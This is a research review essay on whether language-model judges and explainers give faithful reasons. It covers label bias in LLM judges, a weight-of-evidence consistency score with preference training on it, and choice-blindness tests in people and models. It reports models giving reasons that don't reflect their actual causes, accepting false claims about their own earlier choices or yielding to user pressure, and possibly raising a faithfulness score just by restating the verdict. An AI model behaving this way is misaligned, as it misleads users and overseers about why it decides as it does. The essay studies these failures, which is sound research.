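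A preference for a slot would fit what Zarei and colleagues found in four larger judges. When those judges compared summaries of similar length and couldn't declare a tie, swapping the order changed the preferred summary on 24 to 53 percent of pairs. They usually favoured the slot next to the article. In the template that Tapwal and colleagues print, the document comes directly before Summary 1. But position can't be the whole explanation, because the same template gave nearly even splits in the Blind condition.

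Other judges do respond to a label's content. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) labeled two answers to the same question as written in 2025 and in 1950. On 100 pairs of explanatory answers, GPT-4o chose the first answer 72 percent of the time when it was dated 2025 and 42 percent when the dates were swapped. The preference reversed, with a content effect of 15 points, and none of the justifications mentioned the dates. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) avoided position effects by having ten models rate one item at a time. The items were sets of story elements that models had picked from a fixed list, so writing style could not reveal the source. On a seven-point scale, sets averaged about 4.9 when the prompt described them as the judge's own selection and 4.5 when it described them as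 another language model's. The gap was the same whether the judge or another model had actually made the selection.

Labels still affect scores from current models, but less predictably. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) asked three models to rate the writing in four documents and changed only the filename. Compared with a neutral or human-named file, a filename crediting a language model lowered GPT-6.1 Sol's average score by 0.09 on a ten-point scale and Gemini 4 Argon's by 0.20, but raised Claude Sonnet 5.5's by 0.12. Some effects on single documents were larger. When the filename credited a rival company's model, Sonnet scored an essay about chess 0.77 points higher than with a neutral filename, but scored a teaching assignment 0.11 points lower. Popov told the models to return only a number, so the experiment provides no evidence about their reasons.

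### Revisions after the labels are corrected

In the Reveal-After condition, the judges changed their verdicts in 76 to 85 percent of cases under the plain prompt. Tapwal and colleagues interpret this as strong label-anchored revision, but it is hard to reconcile with the other counts. Mistral chose summary 1 for all 1,000 pairs under both Flip and Truth. If the judges responded to corrected labels as they do to the same labels shown from the start, Mistral would revise none of its verdicts and Gemma would revise 20 percent, but the reported rates are 76 and 85 percent.

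The direction of the revisions is also odd. Mistral always chose summary 1 under Flip, so every revision switches away from that summary, just after Mistral is shown that it is the one labelled "LLM". Yet when the label is there from the start, Mistral never rejects the summary.

The second turn may have prompted the change. A judge told that its labels were wrong might infer that its verdict was wrong too. Some models often change their answers when challenged. In *Certainty robustness* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 131 correct answers to 49 after a user replied "You are wrong!", while Gemini 3 Pro went only from 169 to 166. Reveal-After needs a control in which the second turn repeats the original labels and asks for a verdict again. Without it, the revision rate combines the effect of the new labels with the effect of being asked twice.

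### Fixing the evidence before the verdict

Tapwal and colleagues propose a remedy called Proof-Before-Preference. Before it may give a verdict, the judge writes notes on each summary's accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, quoting the passages that support each note. The notes are then fixed, and the judge scores each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion using only the notes. The totals decide the verdict, which comes with a one-sentence justification that must refer to the notes. Committing to the evidence first is meant to give the judge less opportunity to find reasons for a label-driven verdict. However, the labels are still in the printed template, so they could affect which passages the judge quotes. FOLK, the fact-checking method that did best against wrong labels, left the label out of its final prompt.

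With Proof-Before-Preference, the verdicts barely changed. Gemma preferred summary 1 on 34 pairs under Blind and on 39 under each of Truth, Flip and Placebo. None of the five judges' counts for summary 1 differed from its Blind level by more than 10 pairs. After a reveal, the judges revised 5 to 22 percent of their verdicts. When one summary was padded or rewritten in a confident tone, the justifications changed by 0.08 to 0.11, compared with 0.13 to 0.18 under the plain prompt.

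The comparison has a serious confound, because Proof-Before-Preference returned ties on 82 to 94 percent of pairs, while the plain prompt also offered a tie but produced none in 20,000 verdicts. A judge that almost always returns a tie has few preferences for a label to change. It can also write nearly the same justification each time, and one sentence about fixed notes has less room to vary than two to four free sentences. These differences may account for some of the stability in both verdicts and justifications.

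Ties are only part of the explanation, however. The study also tested a structured prompt that names the four criteria but doesn't fix any evidence. This prompt produced ties on 71 to 84 percent of pairs under Blind but only 8 to 22 percent under Truth, where nearly all the new verdicts favoured summary 1. With Proof-Before-Preference, the ties persisted when labels were shown, and the remaining verdicts stayed close to an even split. Something about that procedure, perhaps the fixed notes, seems to have made the verdicts less sensitive to the labels.

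The two human checkers found that a tie is usually the right answer for these pairs. The test doesn't show whether Proof-Before-Preference can still recognise a better summary. Reducing bias can weaken that ability, as Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) show in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* with judges including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They built 100 pairs of answers with the same correct conclusion, in which one answer had citations but a weaker chain of support. Two annotators both preferred the more complete answer in 91 pairs. Stricter instructions to ignore citations removed the judges' bias toward cited answers, but some also turned these real differences into ties. Accuracy on clearly right and wrong answers stayed at 93 percent or higher, so a test with only clear cases would have missed the loss. Tapwal and colleagues could have tested for this loss with their comparisons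 with extractive summaries, but they don't report results for Proof-Before-Preference on those pairs.

Letting a judge declare a tie can reduce instability without fixing the evidence. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that judges forced to pick a winner often gave unstable verdicts on answers they scored almost equally when rating them one at a time. Zarei and colleagues added an "Equal" option and asked the judge to reflect on each criterion first. Together, the two changes reduced disagreement between answer orders by 44 to 65 percent. A fair test of Proof-Before-Preference would compare it with a prompt that produces ties just as often but doesn't fix the evidence.

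Locking in the evidence before the verdict can also make judgments worse if the judge can no longer see the original texts. In *Evidence Lock Before Commitment*, Singh (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 record evidence about two answers in one call, then choose between them in another using only that record. Compared with doing both in a single call, agreement with human preferences fell by 4.3 and 5.6 percentage points, and the verdict changed with the order of the answers 8 to 10 points more often. The human labels in that test never include a tie, so extra ties would count as errors. The Proof-Before-Preference template keeps the document and both summaries in view, which may avoid some of this loss. In *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026), by contrast, a scoring system performed worse without its step for tying scores to evidence in the text.

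### Structured reasoning without fixed evidence

Asking the judges to reason through criteria without holding the evidence fixed often increased the labels' effect. Under Truth, all five judges moved further toward summary 1 with the structured prompt (55 to 71 points) than with the plain prompt (29 to 49 points). Part of this gap arose because the plain prompt left less room for an increase. Gemma chose summary 1 on 54 percent of Blind pairs under the plain prompt, so it could rise by at most 46 points, which it did. Under the structured prompt, it started at about 10 percent and could rise by about 90 points.

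That can't explain everything, because the justifications moved further too. When one summary was padded or made to sound more confident, the distance was 0.22 to 0.28 under the structured prompt and 0.13 to 0.18 under the plain one. Tapwal and colleagues suggest that criteria such as fluency reward a confident tone. The criteria would then give the judge more ways to justify a preference that came from the style.

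The result may not extend to stronger judges. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) found that requiring step-by-step analysis raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human preferences by 7.3 points. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), a thinking mode made verdicts more consistent under every type of bias tested. Both studies examined verdicts, so neither shows whether the justifications also became more stable.

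## Explaining opposite verdicts on the same review

A label naming a summary's source should not change a judge's reasons, because the source has no bearing on which summary is better. But when a model has to explain the label itself, its reasons should change with the label. Zhao and Daumé open with a case in which the reasons changed too little. GPT-4 pointed to a hotel review's very positive language both when it had to explain why the review was truthful and when it had to explain why the review was deceptive. Each explanation looks reasonable alone, but a reader can't learn from either one why a model would choose one verdict over the other.

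### The contrastive requirement

Someone who asks why a review is deceptive usually wants to know why it is deceptive rather than truthful. A good answer is therefore contrastive, meaning it favours one verdict over the other. Zhao and Daumé argue that an explanation must be contrastive to be faithful, and conclude that one that supports both a verdict and its opposite must be unfaithful.

That conclusion seems slightly too strong. A model might, for example, have labeled the review deceptive because it combined positive language with a lack of detail about the room, but mentioned only the positive language in its explanation. The explanation would then give a real cause but omit the one that decided the label. A reason that fits both labels is a poor explanation, but it may be incomplete rather than false.

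An earlier test looked for explanations that contradict each other. In *Make Up Your Mind!*, Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019) studied a model that read two sentences and explained whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. They kept the first sentence fixed, wrote a statement that contradicted the model's explanation, and trained another model to propose a new second sentence that might elicit that statement. Given a caption about a man snowboarding, the original model justified one answer with "Snowboarding is done outside" and another with "Snowboarding is not done outside." Starting from 9,824 test items, the search found an estimated 443 distinct pairs of contradictory explanations with realistic inputs. In *KNOW How to Make Up Your Mind!*, Jang, Majumder and colleagues (2023) built a faster search that found more contradictions. They also found that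 a model whose explanations people rated more highly could contradict itself more often.

Camburu and colleagues note that two contradictory explanations may both accurately report what a model relied on. If a model detects a dog in an image when answering one question but misses it when answering another, the contradiction would come from its perception of the image rather than from its explanations.

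A reason can also be contrastive without influencing the choice. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, had small open models choose between candidates with short profiles, then name one they had ruled out and what its profile lacked. In about 32 percent of the specific complaints, the profile did contain the supposedly missing fact. Where the fact was missing, Rastogi added a sentence supplying it and asked again. With four candidates and one group of three models, this moved the choice to the rejected candidate more often than an irrelevant sentence of similar length did (odds ratio 3.57). The difference was not statistically significant with three other models or with six candidates. At least some of these reasons seem to have influenced the choice, but the evidence is patchy.

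### The consistency score and drift

Zhao and Daumé turn the contrastive requirement into a number by using weight of evidence, a statistical measure of how far a piece of evidence favours one hypothesis over another. Daumé had already worked on this idea with Alvarez-Melis, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2019), in *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations*. Here the evidence is the justification e, and the hypotheses are the label y and its opposite y′. With x for the review and the question about it, the consistency score is

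C(e) = log M(e | x, y) − log M(e | x, y′).

The score is positive when the model is more likely to write e for the label e was meant to explain than for the opposite label, negative when the reverse is true, and 0 when the model is equally likely to write e for either label.

Suppose a model writes only two justifications. When the label is "truthful", it cites specific details 60 percent of the time and positive language 40 percent of the time. When the label is "deceptive", the figures are 10 and 90 percent. As a justification for "truthful", the text about details scores log(0.6 / 0.1) = 1.79, using natural logarithms, and the text about positive language scores log(0.4 / 0.9) = −0.81. The average over the texts the model writes for "truthful" is 0.6 × 1.79 + 0.4 × (−0.81) = 0.75.

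In general, the average over justifications sampled for y is

Σₑ M(e | x, y) × C(e) = Σₑ M(e | x, y) × log [M(e | x, y) / M(e | x, y′)].

The right-hand side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions of texts. It measures how much a justification reveals, on average, about which label the model was explaining. If the model writes the same texts equally often for both labels, even a reader who knows both distributions can't tell which label it was explaining, and the divergence is 0. The value depends on which label's texts are averaged over. In the example, averaging over the texts for "deceptive" gives 0.55 instead of 0.75.

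Single scores can be negative, but the average can't. For any positive number t, log t is at most t − 1. Putting t = M(e | x, y′) / M(e | x, y) and averaging over the texts for y gives

−(average of C) ≤ Σₑ M(e | x, y′) − Σₑ M(e | x, y) ≤ 1 − 1 = 0.

The average of C therefore measures explanation drift directly. It is zero exactly when M(e | x, y) and M(e | x, y′) are the same, and unlike an embedding distance, it reflects any difference between them, even a trivial one. For example, the divergence would be large for a model that opens with "This review is truthful because" or "This review is deceptive because", depending on the label, and then gives identical reasons.

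### The score used in the experiments

Zhao and Daumé did not use C(e) in their experiments, because the probability of a whole text is hard to estimate reliably and depends on its length. They used Bayes' rule to replace it with probabilities of the two verdicts. The rule gives

M(e | x, y) = M(y | x, e) × M(e | x) / M(y | x).

Dividing this by the same expression for y′ removes M(e | x), and taking logarithms leaves the adjusted score:

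C′(e) = log [M(y | x, e) / M(y′ | x, e)] − log [M(y | x) / M(y′ | x)].

The first term is the log-odds of the verdict after the model has read the justification, and the second is the log-odds before. To calculate the first term, the experimenter puts the review and the justification into a new prompt and records the probability the model assigns to each verdict.

If a model is 95 percent confident that a review is truthful, the odds are 19 to 1 and the log-odds are 2.944. If its confidence falls to 80 percent after it reads its own justification, the odds are 4 to 1 and the log-odds are 1.386. The score is the change in log-odds, 1.386 − 2.944, or about −1.56. Zhao and Daumé count any score below zero as inconsistent, so this one counts as inconsistent even though the model still favours "truthful". If the model had started at 50 percent and ended at the same 80 percent, the score would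 have been +1.39. A negative score means that the justification lowered the model's confidence, not that it supports the opposite verdict overall.

### Scores for hotel and product reviews

The experiments used 1,600 hotel reviews from TripAdvisor and 2,000 product reviews from Amazon, half of them truthful and half deceptive. The models were Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, Llama-2-13B-chat and Yi-1.5-9B-chat, which date from 2023 and 2024. Llama-2 and Mistral were close to guessing at first, so Zhao and Daumé fine-tuned the models on labelled reviews. Afterwards they reached F1 scores of 94 on TripAdvisor and 93 on Amazon. (F1 combines how many of a model's detections are right with how many cases it finds, and 100 is perfect.)

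This training taught the models to label reviews but not to explain the labels, so the prompt included a worked example by GPT-4. In one example, GPT-4 explained that a hotel review was truthful partly because the reviewer recommended a different hotel, which it called "a practical and often truthful element in a hotel review". Mistral then gave the same reason, in nearly the same words, for another review that mentioned a Holiday Inn Express. Its justification scored −2.7. Nothing in the set-up connects such borrowed reasons to what the model had learned to look for, so they are unlikely to be faithful.

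Across the two datasets, 85.6 percent of Mistral's justifications scored below zero, as did 75.4 percent of Llama-2's and 61.7 percent of Yi-1.5's. Wrong verdicts are unlikely to be the main reason for these negative scores. *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (2025) found that explanations of wrong predictions mention more words associated with the competing label, but the fine-tuned models were wrong on only a small share of reviews.

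The individual scores are also noisy. Zhao and Daumé calculated them with three wordings of the prompt and compared the rankings. The rank correlations (Kendall's) were between about 0.2 and 0.6, which they call relatively robust. Ignoring ties, this means that the same justification in a pair scores better under two different wordings roughly 60 to 80 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

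### Why the averages should not be negative

Before any training on the score, five of the six averages were negative, ranging from −1.7 (Yi-1.5 on Amazon) to −6.5 (Mistral on Amazon). The sixth, for Yi-1.5 on TripAdvisor, was 1.3.

These figures conflict with the derivation. If a model's probabilities obeyed Bayes' rule, C′(e) would equal C(e), and its average would be a divergence, which can't be negative. (This assumes that the justifications are sampled at random from the model's own probabilities, as Zhao and Daumé describe.) The models' probabilities of writing a justification given a label must therefore be inconsistent with their probabilities of the label given that justification. In effect, a model writes a text to argue for "truthful" and then treats it as evidence for "deceptive".

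So the adjusted score doesn't measure drift in the text. A model could write completely different justifications for the two labels and still get a negative average. That may well have happened here, because GPT-4's worked examples use different stock reasons for each label. The negative scores also don't show that the failure in the opening example is common, because a justification that fits both labels equally well should score about 0, not −5. The 85.6 percent is the share of Mistral's justifications that lowered its confidence. The share that would have fit the opposite label equally well is unknown.

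Other research confirms that models of this size often break Bayes' rule. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) compared the same two quantities in simpler cases, such as how far a stated taste in books changes the probability that someone's favourite author is Jane Austen rather than Shakespeare. The correlation between them ranged from 0.48 to 0.74 and was higher for larger models. The two quantities changed in the same direction only 64 to 76 percent of the time. Every model also changed its probabilities too little, which would shrink the adjusted scores towards zero but couldn't turn a positive average negative.

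The models' confidence before they read a justification may be a bigger part of the explanation. Each model made 20 passes through about a thousand labelled reviews, which could leave it almost certain of its verdicts. Adding a justification makes the prompt unlike those used in training, so the model's confidence may drop whatever the justification contains. A fall from 99.9 to 79 percent scores about −5.6, the same as Mistral's average on TripAdvisor, but Zhao and Daumé don't report the confidences themselves, so this is only a possibility. *Martingale Score* (2025) bases a measure of rationality on the rule that the expected later belief must equal the present one, which a model breaks if its confidence predictably falls when it reads its own reasons.

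Two changes to the test would help. The first is to add a control text of similar length with no bearing on the verdict, which would show how far confidence falls for reasons unrelated to content. The second is to compare the log-odds of "truthful" after a justification for "truthful" with the log-odds after a justification for "deceptive". The model's starting confidence appears in both adjusted scores, so subtracting one from the other cancels it. If the log-odds are 1.4 in one case and −0.5 in the other, the difference is 1.9. For a coherent model, the average difference is the sum of the two divergences, which is 0.75 + 0.55 = 1.30 in the invented example.

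Some current models are much more coherent, at least when they state their probabilities as numbers. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested a related rule, the law of total probability, which requires a direct estimate of an event's probability to match the estimate built up from its possible causes. The average gap was 0.08 log-odds for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.12 for Claude Opus 5.5, or less than 2 percentage points. It was 0.37 for Claude Haiku 5.5, and 0.80 for the same model on chains of claims described only in words. All of these gaps are far smaller than the averages for the review models. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but the results suggest that researchers could repeat the review experiment by asking a current model to state its confidence before and after reading. They would then not need access to the model's token probabilities, which the original method requires.

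### Training on the score

The adjusted score can still be a training target. Zhao and Daumé had each fine-tuned model write 80 explanations of its verdict on every training review, scored them, and paired some of the highest-scoring with some of the lowest-scoring. They then used direct preference optimization to train the model to make the higher-scoring explanation in each pair more likely and the lower-scoring one less likely, relative to its starting probabilities.

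The aim was greater faithfulness, which the score doesn't measure, so a separate test was added. A student model learned to imitate the fine-tuned teacher from 10 or 20 reviews, each with the teacher's verdict and explanation. It then predicted the teacher's verdicts on new reviews without seeing any explanations. The idea is that a faithful explanation contains information about how the teacher decides, so it should make the teacher easier to imitate.

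| Reviews and model | Average score before | Average score after | Student F1, verdicts only | Student F1, original explanations | Student F1, trained explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TripAdvisor, Mistral | −5.6 | −0.5 | 55.5 | 66.2 | 69.8 |
| TripAdvisor, Llama-2 | −3.9 | 2.7 | 59.6 | 58.3 | 63.4 |
| TripAdvisor, Yi-1.5 | 1.3 | 5.1 | 63.0 | 66.0 | 70.9 |
| Amazon, Mistral | −6.5 | −3.7 | 83.2 | 85.2 | 86.7 |
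| Amazon, Llama-2 | −4.4 | −1.8 | 88.6 | 89.2 | 91.6 |
| Amazon, Yi-1.5 | −1.7 | 0.1 | 67.8 | 75.5 | 85.2 |

The average score rose in all six cases, by 1.8 to 6.6 points. Zhao and Daumé also report the gains as percentages, from 43.1 to 292.3 percent, but these are misleading because scores can be zero or negative. The 292.3 percent gain is Yi-1.5's rise from 1.3 to 5.1, which is smaller in points than Llama-2's rise from −3.9 to 2.7 on the same reviews. After training, only those two averages exceeded 2, Zhao and Daumé's threshold for a consistent explanation, and three were still negative.

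The printed examples suggest that a model might raise its score by stating the verdict, without giving better reasons. After training, Mistral's justification for the review that mentioned the Holiday Inn Express began by saying the review was truthful, and its score rose from −2.7 to 2.0. A trained Llama-2 justification began by saying the review was deceptive, and its score rose from −6.0 to −0.6. Neither original justification opened this way. Stating the verdict gives a model that reads the justification an easy cue for its answer. The new Mistral text also seems to misquote the review, turning a complaint about the "view" of walls and windows into a "gift". Two examples can't show how common either problem is, but masking the words "truthful" and "deceptive" before scoring would be a simple check for the first.

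The student's results are better evidence because they don't depend on the consistency score. Training the explanations raised the student's F1 by 1.5 to 9.7 points, and all six gains were statistically significant. The largest gain needs some caution because it averages a rise of 13.9 points for students with 10 examples, whose results varied widely between runs, and 5.5 points for students with 20. It also came from Yi-1.5 on Amazon, where the consistency score rose least, so larger rises in the score didn't reliably bring larger gains for the student.

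The student can improve even if the explanations are unfaithful. The teachers were right on most reviews, so anything that helps a student spot fake reviews also helps it predict the teacher. An explanation could name generally useful cues that the teacher never used. An explanation that repeats the verdict might also help a student learn from only ten examples. A stricter test would check whether the student makes the same mistakes as the teacher, which would show that it had learned something about the teacher and not just about reviews.

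### Later training methods

More recent work mostly trains explanations to match a model's behaviour, instead of comparing the probabilities of two labels. Its results also cast doubt on using a single score to measure faithfulness. In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) used supervised and preference training to improve several measures of faithfulness, one at a time. Some of these measures damage or reword the model's reasoning and check how its answer changes. Training on one measure improved another in only 45 of 72 comparisons on one dataset and 51 of 72 on a second. A rise in the consistency score therefore needs confirmation from a different kind of test, which was the purpose of the student experiment.

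Human ratings are unlikely to show whether a model's explanations are self-consistent. In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025), preference training for self-consistent explanations barely changed how plausible people found them. The average rating was 2.92 out of 3 before training and 2.88 after. The original explanations were already convincing, so readers had little basis for telling them apart from those produced after training.

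*Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to describe its general behaviour accurately. The model stated a rule for when it would refuse a type of request, and separately responded to actual requests of that type. Training favoured rules that fitted the responses. After training, another model using only the stated rules predicted refusals correctly 92 percent of the time, up from 36 percent. Announcing a verdict does not help the model here, because it writes its rule without seeing the response that the rule must match.

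Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, studied explanations of single decisions. They inserted a word or phrase into a question and rewarded the model for mentioning it if and only if it had changed the decision. The correlation between influence and mention rose from near zero to as much as 0.664 in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B. A model that always or never mentioned the insertion would have a correlation of zero. After further checks, they concluded that the models were not simply shortening their explanations or copying the prompt. The effects of training transferred well to new datasets but poorly to new kinds of insertion. Training on random insertions taught Llama, but not Qwen, to disclose a user's stated opinion to some extent. Training on opinions did not carry over to random insertions in either model.

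## Telling a model that it chose the other answer

A false label can also concern the model's own earlier behaviour. The model chooses which of two responses is better, then the user tells it that it chose the other one and asks why. If the model then praises the response it rejected, its justification depends on what the user said it chose, because neither response has changed. The test is adapted from experiments in which many people defended choices they had never made.

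### Choice blindness in people

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. On three of each person's 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead. Participants objected at once in only 13 percent of the 354 swapped trials, and counting those who later reported noticing a swap raised the total to no more than 26 percent. The researchers called this failure to notice choice blindness.

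The reasons people gave for swapped choices were as detailed, emotional and confident as their reasons for real ones. Some reasons cited a feature found only in the photograph they were now holding, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blond woman. Others cited a feature found only in the original choice, such as a smile when the face on the card was solemn. Johansson, Hall and colleagues later compared the wording of 163 reasons for swapped choices with 228 for real ones and found very few differences (*How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, 2006).

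However, people may notice more swaps than they mention. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) swapped eight of each participant's 30 choices between colour photographs on a computer. Participants reported 56 percent of the swaps at once. After the researchers explained the manipulation, participants identified many of the others, which raised the total to 92 percent. Their pupils had also widened, a sign of surprise or arousal, on swapped trials they didn't report at the time. With faces, participants reported 60 percent at once and 72 percent in all, but more than a third of the trials they pointed out afterwards had not been swapped.

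Ten participants in the first of these experiments never objected during it. Eight of them later said they had given reasons for the swapped picture, and nine had assumed the false outcomes were part of the experiment. A fluent justification for a swapped choice is therefore weak evidence that the swap fooled the person who gave it.

### People choosing between AI responses

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) ran the test with text instead of faces. Fifty online participants each compared 20 pairs of AI responses, a kind of judgement that developers use to train language models. On four trials per person, the next page showed the rejected response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one", with a request to justify the choice. Participants pointed out 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9 percent.

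In one trial, the question was why people call Lucifer the "morning star". The participant chose a response about the planet Venus and its association with the Devil. The next page instead showed a response that called Lucifer a planet and the brightest object in the night sky apart from the moon and the sun. The participant praised it as "specific and accurate", citing the statement about brightness.

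That case was not typical. Wu had language models sort the justifications by which response they drew on. Of the 182 that raised no objection, the models traced 42 to the swapped text and 69 to the response the participant had originally chosen. The other 71 were too vague to trace, such as "Good response. I like it". The original choice was therefore the source of 62 percent of the justifications the models could trace. These proportions are rough, because a second check of the justifications traced to the swapped text changed 13 classifications. Wu doesn't report the same sorting for unswapped trials, which would have shown how often the models picked the wrong source.

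Eleven participants objected to at least one swap. Nine more noticed swaps but objected to none, and described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards.

Explanation drift requires the evidence to stay the same. The human study matches this only loosely, because participants could no longer see the response they had chosen when they wrote their justifications. Wu's study of models is a closer match because both responses stayed in view.

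### A false statement about the model's choice

Wu gave 15 models from eight companies 200 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human preferences. In the first turn, the model chose one response from a pair and gave its reasons. In the second turn, the user wrote, for example, "Great, so you preferred Response A" and asked what made Response A stronger. This statement was false in one condition and true in a control condition with the same wording. The model's first answer stayed in the conversation.

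Write x for the task and the two responses, c for the model's choice, r for the reasons it recorded and y for the choice that the user attributes to it. The second justification then has the probability

M(e | x, c, r, y).

In the control, y equals c, and in the other condition, y is the response the model rejected. Comparing the justifications from these two conditions would measure explanation drift directly. Wu used a simpler measure, the acceptance rate, which is how often a model went along with the false statement. GPT-4o-mini classified the replies, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same classification in 95.8 percent of cases.

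Nine of the models, all from 2024 or 2025, accepted the false statement in at most 1.5 percent of trials. The other six accepted it in 4.1 to 33.0 percent.

In one exchange, DeepSeek-V3 reversed both its choice and its reasons. It first chose Response B because B tried to steer the conversation towards practical steps, and called Response A "unhelpful and repetitive". When the user said the model had preferred A, it wrote "Choice: A" and praised A for addressing the user's request for specific information. It now criticised B for introducing "an unnecessary and confusing tangent", apparently referring to the same change of direction it had first given as a reason to choose B.

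This exchange appears to be the one exception in a pilot where DeepSeek-V3 caught 99 of 100 false statements. The model changed its verdict along with its reasons, so the example can't show reasons drifting while the verdict stays the same.

A model might accept the wrong label without having lost track of its choice. The user asks what makes Response A stronger, so the model may be making the case it was asked for, like the people who knowingly gave reasons for a swapped picture. Wu could have tested this with a no-label condition, in which the user asks for the model's reasons without naming a response.

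Wu also reports that models accepted the false statement more often when their initial preference was weak. Wu calls a preference weak when the model had chosen the response that human annotators rejected, which is different from the model being unsure. In those trials, the user was telling the model that it had chosen the response the annotators preferred. The models may have accepted the false statement more often because that response was easier to defend.

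### Removing the earlier reasons

To test whether models relied on their earlier reasons to catch the false statement, Wu added a choice-only condition in which the first turn contained just the chosen letter. DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false statement in 51.7 percent of these trials, up from 1.5 percent.

Removing the reasoning produced a statistically significant increase in choice blindness in only four of the 15 models. One model showed the opposite pattern, and six still caught nearly every false statement. Wu presents the increase in the abstract as a general result, a "surge from near-zero to over 50%", but those figures describe one model.

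Wu concludes that some models detect the false statement by shallow text matching, while the six resistant models go back to the original responses. The acceptance rates don't establish this, because the chosen letter was still in the conversation, whether or not reasons came with it, and a model could catch the false statement by comparing two letters. One possible explanation for DeepSeek-R1's result is that a single letter is easier to overlook than a paragraph of reasons that repeats the choice several times.

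The comparison also changes more than the record of the model's reasons. A model that has to answer with a single letter may choose less carefully, or choose a different response. In a cleaner test, the model would write its reasons and the experimenters would delete them before the second turn, so that the choice stayed the same and only the record of the reasons was missing.

### When the user openly disagrees

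In another condition, the user described the model's choice correctly but added that the other response was much better and that the model should reconsider. The median acceptance rate across 13 models was 91.4 percent. Wu left out the other two models because a coding error had combined the disagreement with a false statement about their choice. Models that firmly corrected a false account of their choice often abandoned that choice when the user disagreed with it.

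The model's choice was still in the conversation, so forgetting can't explain this. Wu attributes it to compliance with social pressure, but the right answer was often unclear in this dataset. Wu's human participants agreed with the dataset's labels only 56.1 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50 percent. The user's opinion could therefore have been a reasonable hint, though the new justifications should have included it as a reason. Wu doesn't report how often they did.

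*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) found that models can give too much weight both to their own first answers and to advice that opposes them. Gemma 3 12B answered questions about the latitudes of cities, then received advice from a fictitious second model and gave a final answer. It changed its answer in 13.1 percent of cases when the prompt displayed its first answer and in 32.5 percent when the prompt hid it. This difference disappeared when the prompt attributed the first answer to another model. With the first answer hidden, opposing advice shifted Gemma's confidence about 2.6 times as much as Bayes' rule would justify.

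A model doesn't always accept a false record of its answer. In another test, the model had to say which of two numbers was even, and the researchers replaced its first answer with the wrong one. It changed the wrong answer 74.5 percent of the time, compared with 8.8 percent when the prompt showed its real answer. The model could check the recorded answer against the question, which it can't do when the choice is arbitrary.

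### A choice with no record

In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) studied arbitrary choices by Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. The prompt listed ten numbered options and told the model to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". After more turns, the user asked which option the model had chosen.

The model had made no choice that it could report. Its state depends only on its fixed parameters and the text so far, and that text, including the word "DONE" that Shkolnikov inserted, was the same in every run. Every run was therefore in the same state before the final question. That state could make some numbers more likely than others, but it couldn't contain a different choice in each run. The later answers varied across the ten options, and this variation must have come from the random sampling of the answer.

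In a second version, the prompt stated that the secret choice was option 8, and the models then gave option 8 about 99.9 percent of the answer probability. In a third, Shkolnikov sampled an option from a model and added it to the conversation. The model's later preference matched that option in about 99 percent of cases.

When the user asked for a reason, the models likewise explained whichever choice was in the history. If the prompt also said that the option was chosen because it was even-numbered, they gave that reason. If the history contained no choice, the model had to make one before explaining it, because the user told it to begin its sentence with the option's number. That number then worked like an assigned label, as a model's own answer does in predict-then-explain.

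The evidence about reasons is weaker than the evidence about choices. Shkolnikov reports the explanation results without percentages, and the scoring rule in the appendix extracts the option number from each sentence, not the reason. It is also obvious that 8 is even, so a model might have given that reason unprompted. A reason that is harder to guess would make a better test.

### Reconstructed and recorded reasons

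If a model's reason for its choice is not recorded in the conversation, the model can only reconstruct one afterwards from what the conversation does contain. A false statement about its choice can then determine which side it argues for, and it can usually find an argument because most responses have some merit. The secret-choice results and the rise in DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate fit this account well. The six models that resisted in the choice-only condition show that a recorded choice can be enough for a model to catch a false statement, though they would still have to reconstruct their reasons for that choice.

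The context for a reconstruction includes more than the visible text. As a model processes a prompt, it stores intermediate results for each token and uses them to generate later tokens. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) gave Llama-3.1-70B open-ended prompts, such as asking it to think of a food and explain why it is interesting. They found that the model tends to select a topic before it writes its first word, and that the stored results for the prompt reflect this plan.

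They then had the model write freely about a food of its own choosing, replaced the stored results for the prompt with those from a prompt about haggis, and asked whether someone else had supplied the beginning of its answer. The model now wrongly reported that someone had. They produced this error in all eight subject areas they tried, though in some areas the error depended on when they made the replacement. The model seems to have compared its answer with a plan in the stored results, even though the plan appeared nowhere in the text.

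This is compatible with Shkolnikov's argument. The stored results depend only on the text and the model's parameters, so two runs with identical text contain the same plan. The plan can reflect what the model was generally likely to say, but it can't preserve an unstated choice that differed from run to run.

A model's internal record of a choice may not include the reason for that choice. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test where researchers put an unlikely word into a model's answer. The model normally said the word was an accident. When the researchers also added a representation of the word to the model's earlier internal activity, the model claimed it had meant to use the word and invented an explanation for why it came to mind.

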